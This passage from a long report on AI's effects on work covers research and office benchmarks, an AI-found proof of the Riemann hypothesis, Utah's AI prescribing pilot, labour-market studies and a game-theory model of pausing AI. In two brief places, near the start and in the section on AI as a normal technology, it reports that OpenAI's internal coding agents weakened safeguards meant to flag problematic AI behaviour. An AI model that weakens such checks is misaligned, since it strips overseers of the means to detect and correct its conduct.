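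OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development", a phrase quoted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But in a survey with hypothetical choices, its median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep AI agents. A researcher who answers this way thinks the work needs people, but considerably fewer of them.

A success rate also does not measure harm an agent does while completing a task. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reported. Staff who supervise agents therefore have to watch how the agents work as well as check the result.

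Choosing which experiment to run next is often cited as a skill at which people will stay ahead of AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, which compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The best expert attempt on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Opus 5.5 to make the same progress. Models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best expert attempts only three or four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score.

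This seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that models are weak at research design. The results probably differ because TasteVal's tasks came with a goal that Jaffe and Sherburn could measure progress towards, while Epoch's researchers wanted the models to work out what was worth investigating and how to present it. If so, AI may already choose experiments better than experts once someone has decided what to improve, but it may still need people to make that decision and to notice when a surprising result is an error in the set-up.

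None of this amounts to automating AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) found early evidence that AI cannot yet do so. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) suggests asking how much output would fall if all the people left. Cotra argues that the answer has always been 100% in every major sector of the economy, because machines stop when nobody operates them. Cotra would call AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. Task scores cannot show how much would be lost without people, because people had already chosen the tasks in each test.

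### Benchmarks built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) introduced a much broader test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. Each task takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare an AI's version with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14% (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). By August, the highest score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard, which covers the 220 public tasks, was 79.9%.

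AI systems scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the website Upwork. The projects took 29 hours on average and cost the clients about $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. An AI system succeeds on a project if experts judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In February the best system succeeded on 4% of projects, while the top GDPval score was 74%.

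Longer projects explain only part of the gap. If a model's chance of success fell by the same proportion with each extra hour, 74% on seven-hour tasks would imply about 29% on 29-hour projects. The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly end in text or office documents, which AI handles well, while the freelance projects involve video, audio and 3D design. Brand and Burnham point out that the test's computer ran Linux, where programs such as Photoshop are not available, so the models had to use weaker substitutes. A freelancer with the same restrictions might have struggled too.

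Task length does not predict the results of APEX-Agents, a test from Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks with professionals. Its tasks, from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take people only about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30%. The tasks' creators had revised them to make them harder for AI and had mixed irrelevant files in with the useful ones. By September, the top score on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page was 75.5%, on a revised version of the test. Some of that rise may be due to the revision, but it shows that using February's 4% on freelance projects to measure what AI can do in December would be risky.

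Tests of programming also differ in what counts as success. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change to a program by whether the person who maintains the program's code would accept it. Code that runs correctly can still fail, for instance because nobody else could understand it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainer's standard comes closer than the others to accountability, because whoever accepts a change has to deal with the problems it causes later.

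Companies' private software is harder still, judging by Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). The top model, Fable 5.1, scored 38.8% on changes to private code that Specific Labs had licensed from businesses, including work on billing and taxes. The models could not have seen this code in training, and they had to work out each company's conventions. The test had only ten tasks, so consistently solving one more would have raised the score by ten percentage points.

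| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents from 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | An expert prefers the AI's version or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours each | An AI grader finds the required facts | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video and audio, about 29 hours each | Experts judge the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% (February 2026) |
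| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | The maintainer would accept the change | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Changes to companies' private software | The change resolves the task | 38.8% (September 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Research, design and data work | The work meets every requirement for staff | No task passed (November 2026) |

An AI's work can also beat a professional's version, as in GDPval, without being good enough to use. If two reports both contain a serious mistake, an expert in GDPval still has to prefer one or call it a tie, whereas Epoch's researchers would have rejected both.

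Like the written medical cases in the previous section, most of these tests give the AI all the information it needs. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but it did not warn her, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose the exclusion if she sold after August 2027. The agent would have received full marks if it had been graded only on the question she asked.

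Results also depend on which occupations are tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields. Their own 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on these tasks despite being weak at software engineering, but it was far behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. An employer would learn more about what AI can do in a particular office by testing it on that office's work from last month than from any of these rankings.

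Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, and that people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. This fits polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, in which people who use AI at work still mostly used it for only part of a task.

### Mathematics

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof with his guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His guidance was therefore useful for much of the work, but Claude did the last part better than he could.

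People were less involved in producing the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, about 9% of the total.

Models that can prove famous conjectures still fail at Epoch's office tasks, and the 9% success rate helps to explain why. A mathematical problem usually comes completely stated, and a failed attempt wastes little besides computing time, so OpenAI could accept failure on nine problems out of ten and publish the rest. An accountant who gave good advice to only one client in ten would soon go out of business, and the other nine clients could not easily tell that their advice was bad.

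Computers can also do much of the checking. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but this is much less work than checking the proof. Whether the proof is accepted no longer depends on human reviewers, who can miss errors or object to correct steps, as the previous section described.

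Only about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Although the model could write the papers, the company was accountable for them and had to make the retractions. That accountability did not require a person to have taken part in each proof.

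People also chose the problems, and some mathematicians think people should keep the work of understanding the answers. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, no machine can replace them. But this protects mathematicians only as long as someone will pay for understanding, and an engineer who just needs a reliable result may be content with the computer's certificate.

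### The Utah prescribing pilot

Medicine has stricter rules about who may decide. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the doctor's role shrinks in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

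The law requires a person to be involved in every prescription for the first 100 patients, but only in occasional checks from the 501st patient on. The claim that "a doctor has to be involved" will therefore remain true while the doctor does less and less. If 10,000 patients used the service, a doctor would approve 1% of their prescriptions in advance and review another 4% afterwards, apart from the weekly samples.

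The early stages can reveal frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. An AI that made no serious mistakes with 100 patients could therefore still have a serious error rate of about 3%, and one that made none with 500 could have a rate of about 0.6%. The state has limited the harm from such errors by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same numbers would be much less reassuring for stronger drugs.

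Besides the acne pilot, Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The acne pilot will produce evidence about the quality of the AI's prescriptions if the reviewing doctors record how often they would have prescribed something else. It cannot show that patients no longer need someone to hold responsible. A doctor who reads a weekly sample has no influence on the prescriptions outside it, so whoever is held responsible when one of those goes wrong will be answering for a decision that no person made.

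## Jobs, hiring and adoption: economic theory and labour-market records

Whether people keep their jobs when AI takes over a task they used to do depends on how well AI does it, what else those people do, how much more customers buy when the price falls, and whether employers are hiring. Economists have theories about these factors. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, payroll and tax records have begun to show whether people who adopt AI do better than those who don't.

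### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. AI is a *substitute* for a worker when it does one of their tasks, and a *complement* when it makes their remaining work more valuable. It can be both for the same person. Software that reviews documents does hours of a lawyer's work, but the lawyer may spend those hours on a better strategy, which clients value more.

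A job's *exposure* to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or do. In the best-known estimate, from 2023, about 19% of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least half the tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas warns against reading such figures as forecasts of job losses. High exposure may mean that each worker gets more done, or that the employer needs fewer workers.

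The tool claim's best support from economic theory is the idea that tasks only people can do gain value as AI takes over the rest. It goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this to workers who divide a fixed amount of time between several tasks.

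Suppose a job has four tasks and the value of its output is the product of their qualities. A worker who spends a quarter of the day on each task achieves a quality of 1, so the output is worth 1. If AI takes over two tasks at the same quality, the worker has half a day for each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, both reach 2 and the output is worth 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Output can rise even if AI does its tasks worse than the worker did. With a quality of 0.6 on both, the output is still worth 1.44. If AI takes over k of n tasks at a fraction q of the worker's former quality, output changes by a factor of q^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k).

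Spending twice as long on a negotiation seldom makes it twice as good, so the real gain would be smaller than these numbers. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output in the first case would double instead of quadrupling. Output would still rise, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses where tasks depend on each other in this way.

Amodei made a similar point in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the result depends partly on which tasks AI automates. If AI does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with unusual cases and client conversations. Fewer people can do that work, so pay may rise while employment falls. If AI automates the hardest part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while pay falls.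 In either case, workers benefit from being good at what AI can't do, which may have little to do with skill in using AI.

Employers have the most reason to automate a worker's last remaining task. Imas imagines a firm that can automate a task for $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ the worker. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. A long-haul truck driver's job consists mostly of one task, so drivers may be at greater risk of being replaced than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that office workers may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

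People may not even keep the tasks they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies work done in a series of steps. Suppose AI handles steps one, two, four and five of a report, and a person would do step three slightly better. Someone has to pass the work to that person, who has to read it and pass it back. If this costs $15 and the improvement is worth only $10, the firm will give step three to AI as well. In the paper's data, AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. This is a problem for Metzl's advice to divide work according to who does each part better.

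*The task is not the job*, a post on the blog Silicon Continent, gives reasons why some bundles of tasks stay together in one job. Customers may bring problems that nobody can sort into easy and difficult ones in advance. Doing one task may help with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Someone also has to take responsibility. Accountants, for example, sign audits and carry the legal risk. The US government expects the number of accountants to grow by 5% over a decade, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks is expected to fall by 6%.

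Travel agents are a less encouraging example from the same post. Online booking took over the easy part of the job, and the agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, but employment fell by more than 60% from its peak around 2000. A survey of today's travel agents would overstate how well adapting to new technology works, because it would leave out most of the people who lost their jobs.

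Some theories assume that people will keep a role. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) splits work into carrying out tasks and evaluating the results, and assumes that people will always do some of the evaluating, however capable AI becomes. In an example with two occupations, a 10% fall in demand for people to carry out tasks reduces total human labour by 7.5% in one occupation and by 5.7% in the one that involves more evaluation. The model is useful for working out what follows if the tool claim is true, but it can't be evidence for that claim.

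### How demand changes total employment

Total employment also depends on how much more people buy when AI makes something cheaper. Economists measure this with the *elasticity* of demand, e. If e is constant and the price falls to a fifth of what it was, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 5^e.

Suppose a product takes 10 hours of labour, and AI learns to do 8 of them at almost no cost. Each unit then needs 2 hours. If the price falls in line with labour costs, it also drops to a fifth. Sales rise by a factor of 5^e while the hours per unit fall by a factor of 5, so total hours change by a factor of 5^(e − 1). The table shows what happens to an industry that started with 100 workers, assuming the working week stays the same.

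| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Workers after AI does 8 of 10 hours | Workers after AI does all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 times | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 | 0 |

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, learning to use AI may determine which 45 of the 100 workers keep their jobs. Learning it is good advice for any one worker, but if all 100 follow it, 55 still lose their jobs. If the elasticity is 1.5, the industry has to recruit, and even slow learners may find work. Training workers can't raise the elasticity, because it depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

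The price may also fall by less than costs. Firms with little competition may keep the old price and take the saving as profit. In that case, sales do not rise and only 20 of the 100 workers remain.

When AI does the last 2 hours, no labour is left, whatever the elasticity. In an industry with high elasticity, employment could therefore grow for years as AI improved and then disappear, with no warning for workers who looked only at the growth.

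People who lose work on one product may find it on another. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, considers an economy in which AI can do that other work too. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. AI then eventually takes part in all *bottleneck* work, meaning work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy. Otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth. People alone might still do work that is less essential to growth, such as crafts or hospitality.

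Wages in this economy do not fall to zero, because workers save compute, which costs money. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before. But no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, so wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero even though everyone might keep a job. Such an economy would need a great deal of compute. Restrepo puts the world's current capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the current capacity of computers.

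### AI as a "normal technology"

Restrepo gives no date for any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI's effects will take decades to unfold. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to spread and change society as those did, and say people should not think of it as a separate species. They offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

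Their prediction rests on a distinction between *invention*, *innovation* and *diffusion*, the spread of AI through the economy. In an example from a review on the law website Jotwell, developing a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each step has its own delays, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't necessarily bring equally fast change at work. Telephone companies had automatic exchanges from the 1890s, but the number of American operators connecting calls by hand grew for about another 30 years, and some were still doing it in the 1970s.

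Narayanan and Kapoor also expect existing institutions to be able to keep AI under human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they advise policymakers to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic government restrictions motivated by fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

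*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responded to a surge of interest in its thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. It cautioned that readers won over by the disappointment might not have understood the thesis, because a single product is weak evidence of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not refute the thesis.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026), on the LessWrong forum, attributes the thesis's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which its author admits to sharing. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the thesis is right. The past year's progress provides better objections.

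AI may speed up its own adoption. New technologies used to spread slowly partly because people had to redesign workplaces, write software and train staff. AI agents can now do some of that work, although their results on companies' private code suggest they are still unreliable at it. The rising share of OpenAI's research tasks that agents complete alone suggests that AI is also speeding up invention. If models improve fast enough, employers may replace a whole system while they are still learning to use it.

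A more serious objection is that some risks do not depend on how widely AI spreads through the economy. Developers use their most capable models internally before most firms have heard of them, and a criminal needs only one copy of a dangerous system. Slow adoption by accountants and hospitals did not stop OpenAI's coding agents from weakening safeguards inside the company. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about employment and still underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

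Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about restrictions also applies only if AI is a normal technology. If it isn't, a government that relied on resilience might face harms from which recovery is impossible. Choosing between the two policies requires an estimate of how likely each case is, and they say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. But reducing uncertainty would help in either case, and people who disagree about superintelligence could support it.

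### Young workers in US payrolls

The most closely watched evidence of job losses comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

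They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed occupation groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

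Firms made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay changed little. The decline was mainly in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern fits the distinction between substitutes and complements, and it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

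This also weakens the tool claim's advice to young people. Being excellent at using AI does little for a 23-year-old if firms stop advertising the jobs in which they could prove it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the formal knowledge graduates bring from their courses more easily than the knowledge people pick up at work. If so, young people need work experience, which firms have become less willing to give them.

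The researchers say they have not shown that AI is the cause, and some of their checks weaken the case that it is. Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 9 percentage points, and the plausible range then just includes zero. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn in college.

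Timing is another difficulty, because young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, boomed during the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. It has now fallen about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak. Of that, 13 points undid the boom and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal does not explain the whole fall. Higher interest rates explain little of it, because adjusting for them hardly changes the result.

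The decline is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which could be due to chance. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample.

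Other American studies disagree too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one study of data up to 2024 that linked exposure to AI with higher employment in whole sectors. It cites another that found less hiring of young people in exposed industries straight after ChatGPT's release, although some of that decline may have begun earlier. Overall, it is more likely than not that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but the 19% figure is a poor estimate of its effect on the whole country.

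### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

The American records show who works where but not who uses AI, while Danish data show both. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Their second survey, in late 2024, covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an updated version of the paper, follows the workers through December 2024.

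AI had already spread widely by then. About 43% of workers had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots, and only 6% had employers who banned them. Even where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% did so every day. Individuals therefore adopted AI much faster than a comparison with electricity might suggest.

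Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay and hours changed after November 2022, a method called *difference-in-differences*. The changes were almost identical, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. They found no gain even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

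This is direct evidence against the promise that people who learn to use AI will soon earn more. Someone who compared only current salaries would have found a premium of up to 9% and might have concluded that learning to use AI raises pay.

Adopters did change occupation slightly more often. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and they tended to go into better-paid occupations. AI may have helped by giving them knowledge they would otherwise have lacked. But people often change jobs because they have found a better-paid one, and the comparison was with workers in general, not with people who switched without using AI.

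Some changes in work do not appear in pay records. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks at workplaces with no AI policy, compared with about 17% where employers promoted AI. Of the new tasks linked to AI, 35% involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. This supports the tool claim's prediction that people will direct and check AI, at least for the chatbots of 2024. Teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work, mostly because their pupils used them.

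Young people's employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but by no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Even the largest difference consistent with the data would explain about 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of these jobs. This weakens the idea that firms replaced juniors as soon as they adopted chatbots, but firms might still have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or because they lost customers to competitors that used it. The American researchers can't settle this because ADP removes firms' names, so they can't tell which ones adopted AI.

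The Danish records also end before firms had the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so they don't measure the effects of agents that can complete a large share of a researcher's tasks alone. They do show that the first two years of chatbots had little effect on pay and hours, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### The American economy in late 2026

More recent figures cover the whole economy but are less useful for identifying causes. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) reports that US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although employers had almost stopped adding workers and payrolls shrank by 6,000. Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing faster than that.

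*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

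Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than earlier trends would have predicted. This is the number of jobs at one time, whereas the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years, and many of the people laid off will have found other work. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs, which leaves 111,000, therefore doesn't give the net gain in jobs. A graphic designer in New York also can't easily become an electrician in Texas, and much of the building work will end when the data centres open.

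Labour's share of income has fallen, which is the direction Restrepo's theory predicts. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US income in the third quarter of 2026. If this continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers need not have become poorer, since labour's share would fall from 50% to about 49% if total income grew by 4% and pay by 2%. The fall may also have causes other than AI doing people's work, because higher profits in any industry would have the same effect.

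### Why the records may mislead

Companies have reasons to misreport why they cut jobs, since blaming AI makes an executive sound modern and avoids a careless-sounding admission of hiring too many people or losing customers. The count of AI layoffs may be too high as a result. It may also be too low, because a firm that stops recruiting has no layoffs to explain, and the decline among young Americans came about this way.

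Payroll records can also miss changes for people who keep their jobs. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI for routine debugging and spends the time saved improving a tool they enjoy working on. The job is better, but their pay and official hours stay the same. The records would also miss it if AI gave someone else a heavier workload and evenings spent checking its output.

Studies that compare adopters with other workers can also miss effects that both groups share, a problem Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept". If AI lowered everyone's pay by the same amount, the comparison would find nothing. They think such effects were negligible in Denmark, partly because 99.5% of the people who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. As more people adopt AI, fewer are left to compare them with.

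An early adopter's advantage may also be temporary. Suppose a copywriter earns $1,000 a week by writing five articles at $200 each. With AI, the copywriter can write ten in the same time, and the first to do so can sell them all at the old price for $2,000. Once every copywriter uses AI, competition cuts the price to $100. If customers then buy twice as many articles, everyone earns $1,000 again. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy only 1.41 times as many, which leaves enough work for 71% of the copywriters. Anyone who refuses to use AI still writes five articles a week and earns at most $500. Each copywriter is therefore better off adopting AI, although copywriters as a group earn the same as before or less, and most of the benefit goes to their customers.

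## Game theory: when competition makes a pause irrational

Each copywriter in the previous section gains by adopting AI, whatever the others do, yet together they can end up earning less. Many people who say nobody can pause AI think companies and countries are in the same position, where all might prefer to slow down but each does better by carrying on. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when pausing would go against a country's own interests. A pause that served everyone's interests could still fail for other reasons, for instance because nobody could check that others were complying.

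### Best responses and equilibria

A *game* consists of players, their possible choices, and *payoffs*, which are numbers for how good each combination of choices is for each player. A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A choice is *dominant* if it is the best response to anything the other player does. A combination of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Neither player can then gain by changing their choice alone, even if the outcome is bad for both.

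The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the *prisoner's dilemma* at the RAND research organisation in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Agreeing beforehand to stay silent doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

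In a *trust game*, promises can help. Suppose two shopkeepers would both rather have Sundays off than earn a day's takings, but either would lose regular customers by closing alone. Each then wants to do what the other does, so both closing and both opening are equilibria. To get their Sundays off, they only need good reason to believe each other's promises to close.

The cannot-pause claim depends heavily on whether AI rivals are more like the suspects or the shopkeepers. A joint pause needs penalties or some other change to the payoffs if the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if they are in a trust game, it needs reassurance that the others will pause too.

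### A simple race

In this illustrative game with invented numbers, two equally capable countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and if both pause, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance. If both race, each independently creates a 15% risk, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or 27.75%. In a catastrophe, neither country wins and each gets −C. If C is 2, for example, a catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it.

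If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is the better choice when 0.85 − 0.15C is greater than 0.5, that is, when C is below 0.35 / 0.15, or about 2.33.

If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.15C, because the country loses the race and still faces the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe. Racing gives the country an even chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, so it is worth 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C. Racing is the better choice if 0.36125 is greater than 0.1275C, which means C is below about 2.83.

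| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Racing dominates |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pausing dominates |

When C is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a C of 1, for example, two racing countries each get a payoff of 0.08, but would each get 0.50 if both paused. When C is between 2.33 and 2.83, it is a trust game. Above 2.83, each country should pause even if its rival doesn't.

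In the middle case, how confident a country must be that its rival will pause depends on C. When C is 2.5, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to do so. The confidence it needs falls from almost certain when C is near 2.33 to hardly any when C is near 2.83.

Suppose losing is less disastrous, with winning worth 0.75 and losing worth 0.25. Racing against a pausing rival is then the better choice if 0.6375 − 0.15C is greater than 0.5, so C must be below about 0.92. Against a racing rival, the threshold is about 1.17. Halving the gap between winning and losing cuts both thresholds by more than half, because a racer takes the same risk for a smaller gain. Besides warning about catastrophe, governments can therefore make a pause more attractive by reducing what the loser stands to lose, for example through a credible promise to share the benefits of AI.

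### A model with a leader and a laggard

Real rivals are seldom equal, and a country that pauses doesn't always lose. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for both in a model of two states. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, although they think the conditions for this are still limited. Two of the seven researchers, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

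Their result depends on four variables:

- The *capability gap* is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race safely still gets 1 − W.
- The *cost of lost control*, C, falls on both states. As in the simple game, it can exceed the value of winning.
- *Uncertainty*, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead.

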